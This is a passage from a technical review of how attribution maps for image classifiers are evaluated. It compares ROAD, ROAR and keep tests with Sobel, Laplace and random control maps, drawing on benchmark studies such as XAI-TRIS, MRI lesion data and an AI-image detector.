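| Share removed | 10–50%, 70%, 90% | 10–90%, steps of 10 | 1–99%, steps of 2 |

The noise in the libraries is a tenth of that in the paper. In the worked patch, noise of 0.1 is a third of the difference between neighbouring columns, while noise of 0.01 would be practically invisible. The smaller value may do no harm in ROAD, which involves no retraining, because the noise was meant to stop a retrained network from learning the averaging rule. But it makes filled areas smoother than fur or grass, and so less like a photograph.

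The effect of the noise also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Most programs normalise an image before passing it to the classifier, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, noise of 0.1 becomes 0.4 in the classifier's input when added before normalisation, but stays 0.1 when added afterwards. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) states that it fills the pixels before normalisation, which makes its noise setting easier to interpret.

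Another possible source of error is that pytorch-grad-cam and Quantus specify the amount to remove differently. In pytorch-grad-cam, the number is a percentile of the map's values, so the default of 80 for MoRF removes the top 20% of pixels. In Quantus, 80 would remove 80% of them. An average over 10, 20 and so on up to 90 is the same under both conventions because the list is symmetric, but a score at a single level can differ.

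The Quantus documentation is also inconsistent about the fill. Its description of ROAD specifies noisy linear imputation, but its list of settings gives replacement with a fixed value as the default, so users should check which one their installed version applies. In pytorch-grad-cam, users can specify other weights for the neighbouring pixels, but the code always uses 1/6 and 1/12.

### Evaluations of ROAD since 2025

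*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of ROAD. It compared ROAD with other metrics on three obviously useless maps: random values, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, and a map that is 1 everywhere except at one pixel. These maps and several real explanation methods were scored on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks. ROAD gave all three useless maps low scores. Average Drop, a popular metric that multiplies the image by the map and measures the loss in class probability, gave the 0.5 map about as good a score as the real methods.

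This is a point in ROAD's favour, but it probably has little to do with the linear fill. Domeniconi and colleagues subtract the MoRF output from the LeRF output, as the combined score does, so random and nearly constant maps tend to score close to zero with any fill. The three maps are also easy to beat because, unlike an edge map, none of them follows the contents of the photograph.

Domeniconi and colleagues also checked the metrics against known answers. They placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, trained networks to recognise the shapes, and treated the pixels of each shape as the correct map. Their own metric, ARCC, correlated best with how closely a method's map matched the correct one. ARCC combines ROAD with two measures that depend on the sizes of the attribution values: how little of the image the map highlights, and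 how much the map changes when it is recomputed on the image after using the map as a mask. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with removable parts, ROAD and ARCC did about equally well. Average Drop did worst on both datasets.

The comparison on the shapes puts ROAD at a disadvantage because the similarity measure uses the attribution values, while ROAD uses only their order. The correct maps are also debatable, since a network could tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner. The FunnyBirds result is better evidence for ROAD because the FunnyBirds score partly measures how the classifier's output changes when a part of the bird is missing.

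The two orders can agree much more closely than they did on Food-101. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) used ROAD to compare nine explanation methods on satellite images of burn scars, and MoRF and LeRF ranked all nine identically. The paper's own method came first, with areas of 0.114 under MoRF and 0.657 under LeRF, compared with 0.128 and 0.629 for the runner-up. Four methods in the middle scored so closely that their identical order is partly luck. Agreement also doesn't prove that the fill is harmless, since the two orders agree automatically when features contribute independently. The paper describes ROAD as a way to reduce the artefacts of removal, not eliminate them.

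*H-Sets* (2026), by contrast, uses only MoRF, on the grounds that the original paper found the same results for both orders. That paper's correlations of 0.58 and −0.03 don't support this. Running the other order would have taken little compute, since ROAD requires no retraining.

Random noise in the fill seems to have little effect on ROAD scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* ran ROAD on ImageNet with three random seeds for the noise and the removal order, and the standard deviation of the scores never exceeded 0.003. ROAD is therefore repeatable with fixed settings, but this test doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different noise level or fill.

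For vision transformers, attention masking may make filling pixels unnecessary. Poolpol and colleagues cite ROAD as an answer to the problems of fixed fills, but use attention masking for their main results.

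## The Sobel edge map as a model-independent baseline

A Sobel edge map is a more demanding control than a random or constant map because it follows the contents of the photograph.

### The two filters

Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented the filter at Stanford in 1968 as a cheap way to estimate how steeply brightness changes around a pixel. It uses two fixed 3-by-3 grids of numbers, called kernels:

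| Kernel for $G_x$ | | | | Kernel for $G_y$ | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The program lays each kernel over a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiplies each brightness by the number on top of it, and adds up the nine products. $G_x$ measures change from left to right and $G_y$ change from top to bottom. The edge strength, or magnitude, combines them:

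$$G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$$

In a patch with three identical rows, whose columns have brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the right column contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to $G_x$ and the left column contributes −0.2 × 4 = −0.8, so $G_x$ is 2.4. The top and bottom rows cancel, so $G_y$ is 0 and the magnitude is 2.4. The patch centered one pixel to the right, with columns 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, also has a magnitude of 2.4. Flat patches have a magnitude of 0, so a sharp step appears in the map as a line two pixels wide.

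Huamán's *Sobel Derivatives*, a tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, blurs the image slightly to reduce noise and converts it to greyscale before applying the filters. After the conversion, a red berry on a green leaf has no edge if the two have the same grey value. Huamán also gives a formula that is faster to compute, $|G_x| + |G_y|$, but it changes the ranking. A straight step from black to white gets 4 under both formulas, while a diagonal step gets 4.24 under the square root and 6 under the sum.

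For a removal test, the program sorts the pixels by magnitude. In a 224-by-224 image, removing the top 10% under MoRF removes the roughly 5,000 pixels with the sharpest brightness changes, while LeRF starts with the flattest areas. In the photograph of the cat on the sofa, the outlines of the ears would probably rank high, but so would the whiskers and any pattern on the sofa.

### What each control map tests

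Several other maps also need no classifier. Each one isolates a different way of getting a good score without explaining anything.

| Control map | Ranks pixels by | Controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Damage that removal does to any picture |
| Constant | The program's tie rule | Quirks of the program |
| Centre-weighted | Closeness to the centre | Photographers' habit of centring the subject |
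| Raw image | Brightness | Bright objects, and fills that change bright pixels most |
| Sobel | Steepness of brightness change | Outlines and texture |
| Laplace filter | Difference from the surrounding pixels | Fine detail |

Beating the random map shows that a ranking contains some information about which pixels affect the output, but that information may come entirely from the picture. Beating the edge map is evidence that the ranking contains information beyond outlines and texture, though this could still be another property of the picture, such as the subject's position.

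The raw image is a useful control for Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, because the method then multiplies the averaged gradients by the image itself.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) included four of these controls in *XAI-TRIS*: random values, the input image, and the Sobel and Laplace filters. They hid small block shapes in noisy 64-by-64 images, trained networks to tell the shapes apart, and scored 16 explanation methods by how well their maps matched the shapes' pixels. When the shapes could appear anywhere and in any rotation on a smooth, cloudy background, the Laplace filter beat nearly every method, probably because the shape's outline was the sharpest thing in the picture and the filter could find it without information about the classes. Clark and colleagues advise caution about this setting because the shapes stood out so strongly.

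The strongest control also depends on what the test measures. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of AI-generated product photographs, with random, centre-weighted and edge maps as controls. On 200 photographs with AI-made local edits, the centre map scored 0.462 for overlap with the edited region, almost the same as the best explanation method (0.466) and far above the random map (0.170). The edge map's peak fell inside the region in 65% of cases, a higher rate than for any method that returned a usable map for every photograph. But in the removal test, neither the centre map nor the edge map clearly beat the random map. The edited regions were often near the centre and had visible outlines, so these two maps could locate them whether or not the detector relied on those pixels.

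### "Lower bound" as an expectation

Hooker and colleagues call the random and Sobel rankings "a lower bound in performance that we would expect all interpretability methods to outperform". The best possible method can't do worse than the best control, because explanation methods have access to both the image and the classifier, and one could return an edge map without using the classifier. But a particular method may be designed poorly and score below the controls, so outperforming them is expected rather than guaranteed.

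A programming error can make a correct map score worse than a random order. In the five-pixel example, flipping the sign of the correct map reverses its order and lowers its MoRF score from 0.708 to 0.292, while a random order averages 0.5. An edge map can also score below random. For example, if a classifier recognises beaches by large areas of even blue, the edge map ranks those areas last.

In a removal test on 60 fully generated images, Kuturin and colleagues measured how much more the detector's score fell when they removed a map's top-ranked regions than when they removed a random map's. The centre map, which doesn't use the detector, scored below random, at −0.058 (95% interval −0.120 to −0.002). So did a version of Grad-CAM that does use it, at −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011). The edge map averaged −0.037, but its interval included zero. One possible reason for the below-random scores is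 that traces of image generation are spread over the whole picture, so random removal reaches more of them than removal in one place.

An uninformative map can perform better than random, although *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* describes its random control as bounding the performance of such a map. For example, a centre-weighted blob could beat the random control if most of the hands are near the middle of the image.

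In ROAR, a better pixel ranking makes the retrained network less accurate, so a good method's accuracy curve should lie below the control's.

### How the fill can favour edges

In ROAD, an edge map may also benefit from the way the test fills in removed pixels. Rong and colleagues replace a removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. Because the weights add up to one, the error at a single removed pixel, before any noise, is

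$$\hat{x}_0 - x_0 = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} (x_k - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} (x_k - x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the original value, $\hat{x}_0$ the filled value and $x_k$ the neighbours. This expression is a discrete Laplacian, a measure of how far a pixel differs from its surroundings. The Laplace filter computes the same kind of quantity with slightly different weights. So the fill changes a pixel a lot where a Laplace filter responds strongly, and hardly at all in flat areas.

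The Sobel filter measures something slightly different, as four patches with identical rows show:

| Columns | Sobel magnitude | Centre before | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Step: 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Even ramp: 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thin line: 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The step and the ramp have the same Sobel magnitude, but the fill changes only the step. It changes the centre of the thin line most, although the Sobel magnitude there is zero. In flat areas, however, the Sobel magnitude is low and the fill changes little. LeRF removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so with an edge map its early steps remove pixels that the fill restores almost exactly. The output of most classifiers will then hardly change, and the edge map gets a good score whatever the classifier relies on.

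The beach classifier shows how misleading this could be. With a correct map, LeRF removes the blue areas last, so the output stays high. With the edge map, LeRF removes them first, but the fill restores the blue from the surrounding pixels, so the output also stays high. Both maps score well, even though the edge map ranks the most important areas as the least important.

When the test removes many neighbouring pixels together, small errors in the fill grow. Suppose the brightness curves so slightly that filling a single removed column gives an error of only 0.0005. If the same curve continues across a strip of 39 removed columns, the error in the middle reaches 0.2, as large as at the step. The edge map should therefore have the greatest advantage early in the test, or in images whose smooth areas are truly even.

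Research on image compression suggests that the advantage can persist after most pixels are gone. Homogeneous diffusion inpainting stores a small share of an image's pixels and fills in the rest by solving the Laplace equation. ROAD's fill is similar but adds noise. *Efficient Parallel Data Optimization for Homogeneous Diffusion Inpainting of 4K Images* (2024) notes that earlier versions stored the pixels on either side of each edge, which a Sobel map ranks highest at a sharp step. *An extended Krylov subspace method for decoding edge-based compressed images* (2021) explains that reconstruction errors are large where the Laplacian is large, so those pixels should be stored. One of its examples stores the 10% of pixels with the largest values. A LeRF test that removes the 90% of pixels that an edge map ranks lowest does nearly the same thing, so the picture may remain quite recognisable.

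A strict edge ranking isn't the best choice for reconstruction, though. *Connecting Image Inpainting with Denoising in the Homogeneous Diffusion Setting* (2023) cites a result by Belhachmi and colleagues that the density of stored pixels should be proportional to the size of the Laplacian. That rule keeps a few pixels in gently shaded areas, where a strict ranking may keep none.

The advantage should be smaller under MoRF. If the two-pixel line along a straight step between 0.2 and 0.8 is removed, the fill replaces those pixels with 0.4 and 0.6. The sharp step becomes a short ramp in the same place, so the object keeps a soft outline. Whether that lowers the output depends on how much the classifier relies on sharp edges.

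Noise weakens the effect. At the original paper's noise level of 0.1, the noise changes even a flat pixel by half as much as the fill changes the step. At pytorch-grad-cam's level of 0.01, on the same brightness scale, flat pixels barely change, so the library's version should favour edge maps more than the original does.

All of this is deduced from the formula for the fill, not from experiments. It could be tested by running LeRF with the same edge maps on several classifiers that rely on different features, once with mean-colour fill and once with ROAD's. If the edge map's lead over random appears for every classifier but only with ROAD's fill, the fill is probably responsible.

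Other fills also have biases. Black fill changes bright pixels most, so the raw image is its matching control. Mean-colour fill changes pixels furthest from the mean most. For any fill, a researcher can build a matching control without running the classifier by ranking pixels by how much the fill changes them.

### The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial's numbers

The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial compares Grad-CAM with a Sobel map on one image. With ROAD under MoRF, the output changed by −0.00136 for Grad-CAM, +0.00018 for the Sobel map and −0.00145 for an empty map. A larger drop is better, so Grad-CAM scored better than the Sobel map, but the empty map scored better than both.

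We can conclude very little from these scores. The empty map's score depends on how the program breaks ties, and its lead over Grad-CAM is only 0.00009. Grad-CAM leads Sobel by 0.00154, but the fill contains random noise, and a different draw could change the scores. Even with the noise fixed, a single photograph can't show how the methods compare on others. If the difference between the Grad-CAM and Sobel scores varied across images with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 16,000 images to distinguish an average lead of 0.00154 from zero at the usual 95% level.

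Small changes are also hard to interpret without the starting value. If the output is a probability that starts at 0.999, lowering the class score by 1 reduces the probability by only about 0.0017. If the probability starts at 0.5, a drop of 0.00136 corresponds to a drop of about 0.005 in the class score. Kuturin and colleagues had a similar problem with an earlier version of their detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. None of the seventeen maps had a measurable advantage over random on that detector, but twelve did on its replacement.

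The tutorial's results also don't test the Laplacian argument, which mainly predicts that edge maps will score well under LeRF. The change for Sobel under MoRF was tiny, which fits the idea that the fill only softens outlines, but the changes for the other two maps were tiny too.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The edge map should come from the same crop, at the same size, as the classifier's input. In a large original photograph, the filter responds to hairs and fabric threads that disappear when the program shrinks the picture. Padding the image with zeros also creates a false edge around it. A flat area of brightness 0.5 gets a magnitude of 2 along the border, which is enough to outrank many real edges.

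Resolution is harder to equalise. A Grad-CAM map consists of a few large cells, so it removes solid areas, while a Sobel map removes thin lines that the fill can easily bridge. If Grad-CAM scores better, the shape of the removed areas may be the reason. Averaging the edge map over the same cells and enlarging it in the same way removes most of this difference, and a random map needs the same treatment. For fine-grained methods, the equivalent step is to smooth all the maps with the same filter. This matters because Song and colleagues found that smoothing alone usually improves a ROAR score. Averaging turns the edge map into a map of how busy each area is, so it makes sense to report both the original and averaged versions.

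Ties can distort the edge ranking. The copy of pytorch-grad-cam's *sobel_cam.py* on Hugging Face computes an edge map by converting $|G_x|$ and $|G_y|$ to whole numbers, capping each at 255, and averaging them. In an image with brightness from 0 to 255, every vertical or horizontal step of at least 64 levels therefore gets the same value, 128. A diagonal step of 85 levels gets 255, so it outranks a vertical or horizontal step from black to white, although its exact magnitude is only about a third as large. Using the square-root formula with decimal numbers avoids this. Any remaining ties, such as those in flat areas, should be broken by the same rule for every map, preferably a random one.

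The evaluation also needs a rule for scoring blank maps. In Kuturin and colleagues' experiment, the Grad-CAM variant that scored below random returned a blank map for 7 of the 200 edited photographs and 9 of the 60 generated ones. Leaving those images out for one method but not for the controls would compare scores on different sets of images, so they also report localisation scores in which a blank map counts as zero.

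Comparing two maps on the same image and averaging the differences removes much of the variation between easy and hard photographs. Even so, the 95% interval for the edge map's advantage over random ran from −0.009 to 0.040 on the 200 edited photographs, and it was almost twice as wide on the 60 generated ones. The full set of 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes, and near-duplicates add less information than photographs of separate scenes. Treating each scene as one unit widened the intervals by 5 to 64%.

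The choice of control can also change whether a map passes. Kuturin and colleagues require a map to beat the best trivial control, but for removal tests they used the random map. The weakest of the twelve maps that passed on edited photographs had an advantage of 0.045 over random. The centre map had an advantage of 0.037, with a wide interval, so the weakest map beat it by only 0.008. They also ran their main test with only one fill, blur, although on the earlier detector, switching from blur to the mean colour had reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of their own maps.

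## Experiments that compare explanation methods with edge maps

In their ROAR experiments, Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels with a Sobel map as well as with explanation methods, and they repeated the experiments with KAR, the keep test. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, with a tenth of the pixels left. The "removed" columns are for images missing the top-ranked 90% of pixels, so lower accuracy is better, while the "kept" columns are for images with only the top-ranked 10%, so higher accuracy is better. With whole images, the networks reached 66.65% on Birdsnap, 84.54% on Food-101 and 76.68% on ImageNet.

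| Ranking | Birdsnap, removed | Birdsnap, kept | Food-101, removed | Food-101, kept | ImageNet, removed | ImageNet, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 62.64 | 80.87 | 82.35 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
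| Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 62.59 | 75.69 | 77.31 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with gradient | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backprop | 5.21 | 49.32 | 24.95 | 68.10 | 15.53 | 62.42 |

In the removal test, the Sobel map does worse than the random ranking on all three datasets. The gap is even wider with 70% of the pixels removed, at 7.4 points on Birdsnap, 4.1 on Food-101 and 3.5 on ImageNet. The Sobel map is therefore the weaker control here, but the three basic methods (gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) still do worse than it.

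With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backprop beats both the Sobel and random controls on every dataset, although Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods do worse than random at every removal level. On Birdsnap it lowers accuracy to 58.5%, compared with 59.7% for Sobel and 60.1% for random. The margins are small and disappear at higher removal levels.

SmoothGrad-Squared beats both controls by a wide margin, and VarGrad's results are very similar.

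### Why the results reverse when pixels are kept

In the keep test on Birdsnap, the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest give only slightly better accuracy than those it ranks lowest. Keeping the top-ranked tenth gives 62.64%, which is four points below the accuracy for whole images and far above both controls, while keeping the bottom-ranked tenth gives 60.30%. The difference should be much larger than 2.3 points if the ranking separated useful pixels from useless ones. For SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backprop, it is 44 points.

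Hooker and colleagues tested twelve methods on Birdsnap, if each SmoothGrad and VarGrad version is counted separately. The rank correlation between the methods' "kept" and "removed" accuracies is 0.90. Since high accuracy is good in the keep test and bad in the removal test, the ranking of methods nearly reverses between the two.

Mask leakage would produce this pattern, because it keeps accuracy high in both tests. The results for SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients fit this explanation well. Networks retrained without the half of the pixels it ranked highest reached 66.65% accuracy on Birdsnap, the same as with whole images. In Rong and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, networks reached almost 80% accuracy from this method's masks alone.

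The Sobel results are consistent with this. The sharpest tenth of an image and the flattest tenth contain very different pixel values, but they support nearly the same accuracy on every dataset (44.81% and 44.33% on Birdsnap). Both have a pattern of holes that follows the outlines in the picture, which may explain the similar accuracy, though edges and flat areas could also happen to be about equally informative.

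Besides leakage, negative scores probably contribute, since squaring the Guided Backprop scores improved the result at 90% removal by 8.4 points.

How scattered the selected pixels are also matters. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels from all over the picture. If the tenth of the pixels that is kept forms a single block, it shows only one part of the picture. This may be why SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backprop scores slightly below random selection in the keep test on ImageNet. But scatter can't explain why Integrated Gradients beats random selection there, because randomly selected pixels are at least as scattered.

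The big win in the removal test is also less impressive because removing a solid block can itself lower accuracy. When Song and colleagues removed a random rectangle from bird photographs, accuracy fell about as far as it does with SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backprop on Birdsnap. The set-ups differ, but a Sobel map of thin lines clearly doesn't control for this effect.

### XAI-TRIS

Retraining tests can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows which pixels of a bird photograph carry the information. For XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues made their own images, so they did know. Each image mixes a shape with a background:

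$$x = \alpha\,(\text{shape}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{background})$$

The shapes are tetrominoes, figures made of four square blocks. XAI-TRIS uses the T and the L. There are four tasks, each with 40,000 images:

| Task | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it |
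| Rigid | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in one of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes appear in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other, so the correct answer includes both the place where one shape appears and the place where the other is missing.

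The background is independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise that looks like clouds, or a greyscale ImageNet photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every task, and a logistic regression on the linear one. They then compared the maps from the sixteen explanation methods and the four controls with the pixels of the shape, without removing any pixels.

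They used three scores. Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as the shape has and gives the share that lie inside it. The second score uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats the map and the shape as two piles of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. They divide this by the largest possible distance in the image and subtract it from one, so that 1 is perfect. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of the map's total importance that falls on the set $F$ of correct pixels:

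$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. A map that marks only one block of the T gets a perfect IMA.

With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the explanation methods in both the XOR and rigid tasks. In some other settings, the control maps matched or beat individual methods. No method was best in every setting. The filters did this well even though the EMD score penalises outlines. When Clark and colleagues scored four idealised maps, the one that traced only the outline of the shape came last, behind one that filled in part of it.

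Whether a method beats the Laplace map also depends partly on the network it explains. In the rigid task with smoothed noise, some methods produced much better maps for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, although the two networks were almost equally accurate (100% and 99.5%). The Laplace map is the same for both networks.

Clark and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the networks reached at least 80% accuracy. With smoothed noise, this required an $\alpha$ of 0.02 in the linear task but 0.375 in the rigid task, which is why the shapes stand out so much in the rigid task. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, ran a similar comparison on the linear, rigid and XOR tasks and tuned the adjustable methods against the known shapes. They found the Sobel and Laplace filters competitive only in the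 rigid task with smoothed noise. The filters' success therefore seems less robust in the XOR task than in the rigid one.

### Suppressor variables

Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to *suppressor variables*, inputs that contain no information about the class by themselves but help a model cancel noise in other inputs. In a photograph, part of the background may show how bright the lighting is, and a classifier can use that information to correct the brightness of the object.

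Gjølbye and colleagues give a minimal example with two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ an unrelated disturbance. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a map based on the weights ranks both inputs equally, although $x_2$ contains no signal. In XAI-TRIS, smoothing makes neighbouring noise values similar, so the network can use a pixel just outside the T to estimate and subtract some of the noise on top of the T.

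Whether a map should mark a suppressor depends on what the map is meant to show. The model uses the suppressor $x_2$, so a faithful map has to mark it. XAI-TRIS counts that mark as an error because its correct answer includes only pixels with a statistical link to the class.

The main objection to using XAI-TRIS as a test of faithfulness is that its correct answer describes the data, while an attribution map is supposed to describe the model. A network could also tell a T from an L by the position of the fourth block and ignore the other three. Clark and colleagues accept this possibility, and chose EMD and IMA partly because these scores are lenient about missing pixels. But the scores are not lenient toward a map that correctly marks a suppressor.

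They reply that users often expect a map to show features that are truly related to the class, and that this property, unlike faithfulness, has an objective definition. That expectation is reasonable, particularly for someone looking for signs of a disease. But it changes what it means for a method to score worse than the Laplace filter. The filter never marks a smooth background that the network uses to cancel noise, so it can score better partly because it doesn't use the network at all.

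Some methods are designed to give users what they want. The Pattern method ranks each input by its covariance with the model's output instead of using the model's weights. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, the covariance is positive for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$, so the suppressor disappears from the map. Gjølbye and colleagues extended Pattern to nonlinear models with PatternLocal. It beat the other explanation methods and the filters in the rigid and XOR tasks, except that the filters matched or beat it in the rigid task with smoothed noise.

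### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, used more realistic images. They took brain MRI slices from healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each, either all round or all irregular. A VGG-16 network classified each slice by lesion type. They scored the attribution maps by precision, with the lesion pixels as the correct answer. They used Sobel and Laplace filters and the maps of an untrained network as controls.

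Oliveira and colleagues mainly studied how pre-training affects the maps. One version of the network had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and another had learned to tell male from female brains. They then fine-tuned each version on the lesions, updating anything from the first block of layers to the whole network.

The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans had better maps. Maps generally improved as more layers were fine-tuned. Map quality varied widely between slices, even though the comparison included only the 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly. An edge map of a slice would be the same for every network, so the differences between networks show that the methods' maps depend on what the network learned.

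Oliveira and colleagues plot the filters' scores without giving numbers. Gjølbye and colleagues give numbers for a smaller convolutional network and 7,500 slices made in the same way. Both of their scores count errors, so lower is better.

| Map | Normalised EMD | Share of importance outside the lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.933 |
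| Laplace | 0.131 | 0.956 |
| Sobel | 0.137 | 0.950 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 |

Integrated Gradients clearly beats both filters here, and the other gradient methods beat them by less. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that the lesions, unlike the tetrominoes, have soft borders, so the filters respond to the anatomy of the brain instead.

Even so, the best method puts 89% of its importance outside the lesions. Comparing it with a random map would have helped show how good that result is, because a map spread evenly over the slice also scores well below 1 if the lesions are large.

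PatternLocal, which the paper introduces, does worse than both filters in this table. It ranks first on EMD, with 0.102, only when Gjølbye and colleagues discard importance of 0.9 or below on a scale that ends at 1. They consider this the more realistic comparison, since people look mainly at the brightest regions. With this threshold, Laplace scores 0.185 and Sobel 0.276, and practically none of the filters' remaining importance lies on a lesion. Integrated Gradients does worse than before on EMD, at 0.166, but has the smallest share of importance outside the lesions, 0.538. The ranking thus depends heavily on the threshold, but Integrated Gradients outperforms both filters in either case.

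### A watermark that matters to only some networks

An attribution map can resemble an edge map because the classifier relies on edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps follow what a network has learned. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the class. In the second, half of each class had it. The third had no watermarks.

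The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well they separate the classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. The networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for test photographs with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients and four other methods. They divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, regardless of which photographs the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2% or 3%. When the ratio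 was computed from a Laplace filter's output or the raw image instead, the presence of the watermark explained 39% and 51% of the variation, respectively.

The two kinds of network differed in the expected direction for every method, but the difference was tiny compared with the effect of the watermark itself. A highlighted watermark in one of these maps therefore does not show that the network had learned to use it as a clue.

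This is strong evidence that the maps are a poor way to detect such clues. It is weaker evidence that they are unfaithful, because a watermark can affect a network's output even when it carries no information about the label. The maps gave the watermark the most importance for the networks trained without watermarks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. The watermark evidently affected these networks' outputs, so a faithful map should highlight it. Every test photograph exists with and without the watermark, so comparing a network's outputs for the two versions would show how large the effect was.

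A further experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values and dark pixels had high ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. The watermark brightens the pixels it covers. With the reversed encoding, Gradient SHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave those pixels less importance than they did without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. The reversal does not affect the Laplace filter.

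For Integrated Gradients, part of this follows from the reference image. If that image is all zeros, reversing the encoding turns it from black to white, so bright pixels are now close to it and get low scores. Maps from Deconvolution and another version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark, as an edge filter does. The raw image is therefore the stricter control for some methods, and the edge map is stricter for others.

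### Heatmaps for an AI-image detector

Explanation methods can also clearly outperform edge maps in removal tests, as in the study of AI-generated product photographs by Kuturin and colleagues. The table gives each map's advantage over a random map in the removal test and its overlap with the edited region, measured as average precision over pixels. Higher is better for both.

| Map | Advantage, edited photos | Advantage, generated photos | Overlap with the edit |
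|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Centre-weighted | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

RISE did about as well as occlusion in the removal test, with scores of 0.177 and 0.106. Its overlap score would mean little because only 5 of its 200 maps on edited photographs contained any positive values.

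On edited photographs, all the explanation methods except the three in the Grad-CAM family beat the random map. Kuturin and colleagues give intervals only for the advantage over random, not for the advantage over the edge map. But eight methods have intervals entirely above the edge map's interval on edited photographs, and eight do on generated photographs. The maps from those methods must contain information about the detector that outlines don't provide.

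The size of the lead is less certain. The test blurred regions of the image, and occlusion also ranks regions by blurring them, which partly explains its high score. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad don't have this advantage, and both still beat the edge map on both sets of photographs.

If Kuturin and colleagues had measured only overlap, they would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. The edge map scored higher on overlap than occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and the centre map scored higher still. One of the paper's own methods passed the removal test on both sets but scored 0.138 on overlap, below the random map, so the pixels the detector relies on evidently don't coincide with the edited region.

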